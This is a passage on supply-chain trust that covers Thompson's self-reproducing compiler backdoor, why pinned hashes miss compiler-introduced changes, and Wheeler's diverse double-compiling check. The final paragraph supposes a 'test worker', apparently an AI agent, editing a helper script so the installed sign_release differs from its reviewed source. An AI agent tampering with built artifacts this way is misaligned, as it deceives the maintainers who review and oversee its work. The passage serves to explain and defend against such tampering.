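Even a perfect review of source code can miss a change made while building the program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how this could happen with a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C, so people used each version to build the next.

Thompson described two changes to that compiler. The first made it add a flaw to the Unix login program whenever it compiled it, which let him use a password he knew to log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this change. The second made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.

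Thompson could then build the altered compiler once, install it and delete both changes from the source. The source of the compiler and the login program would be clean, but compiling them would still produce an altered compiler and a login program that accepted his password. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that any program that handles other programs could be altered in the same way, and that such flaws are harder to find the closer they are to the hardware.

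A pinned hash does not reveal a change introduced by the compiler. If a maintainer reviews clean source, compiles it with an altered compiler and pins the result, the hash will match every time the altered program runs. To detect the change, the project would have to compare the program with one built using different tools. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a way to do this for compilers. A second, unrelated compiler builds the suspect compiler from its source, and the resulting compiler builds the same source again. The final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. This method requires a build process that always produces the same output from the same input, and a second compiler that doesn't contain the same hidden change.

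The test worker could use a simpler method than Thompson's compiler, editing a helper script in the two-step example to alter the installed `sign_release` without changing the function's source in the repository. The maintainer therefore has to take the hash from a build that the worker could not influence, or have someone repeat the build on a separate machine and compare the results.
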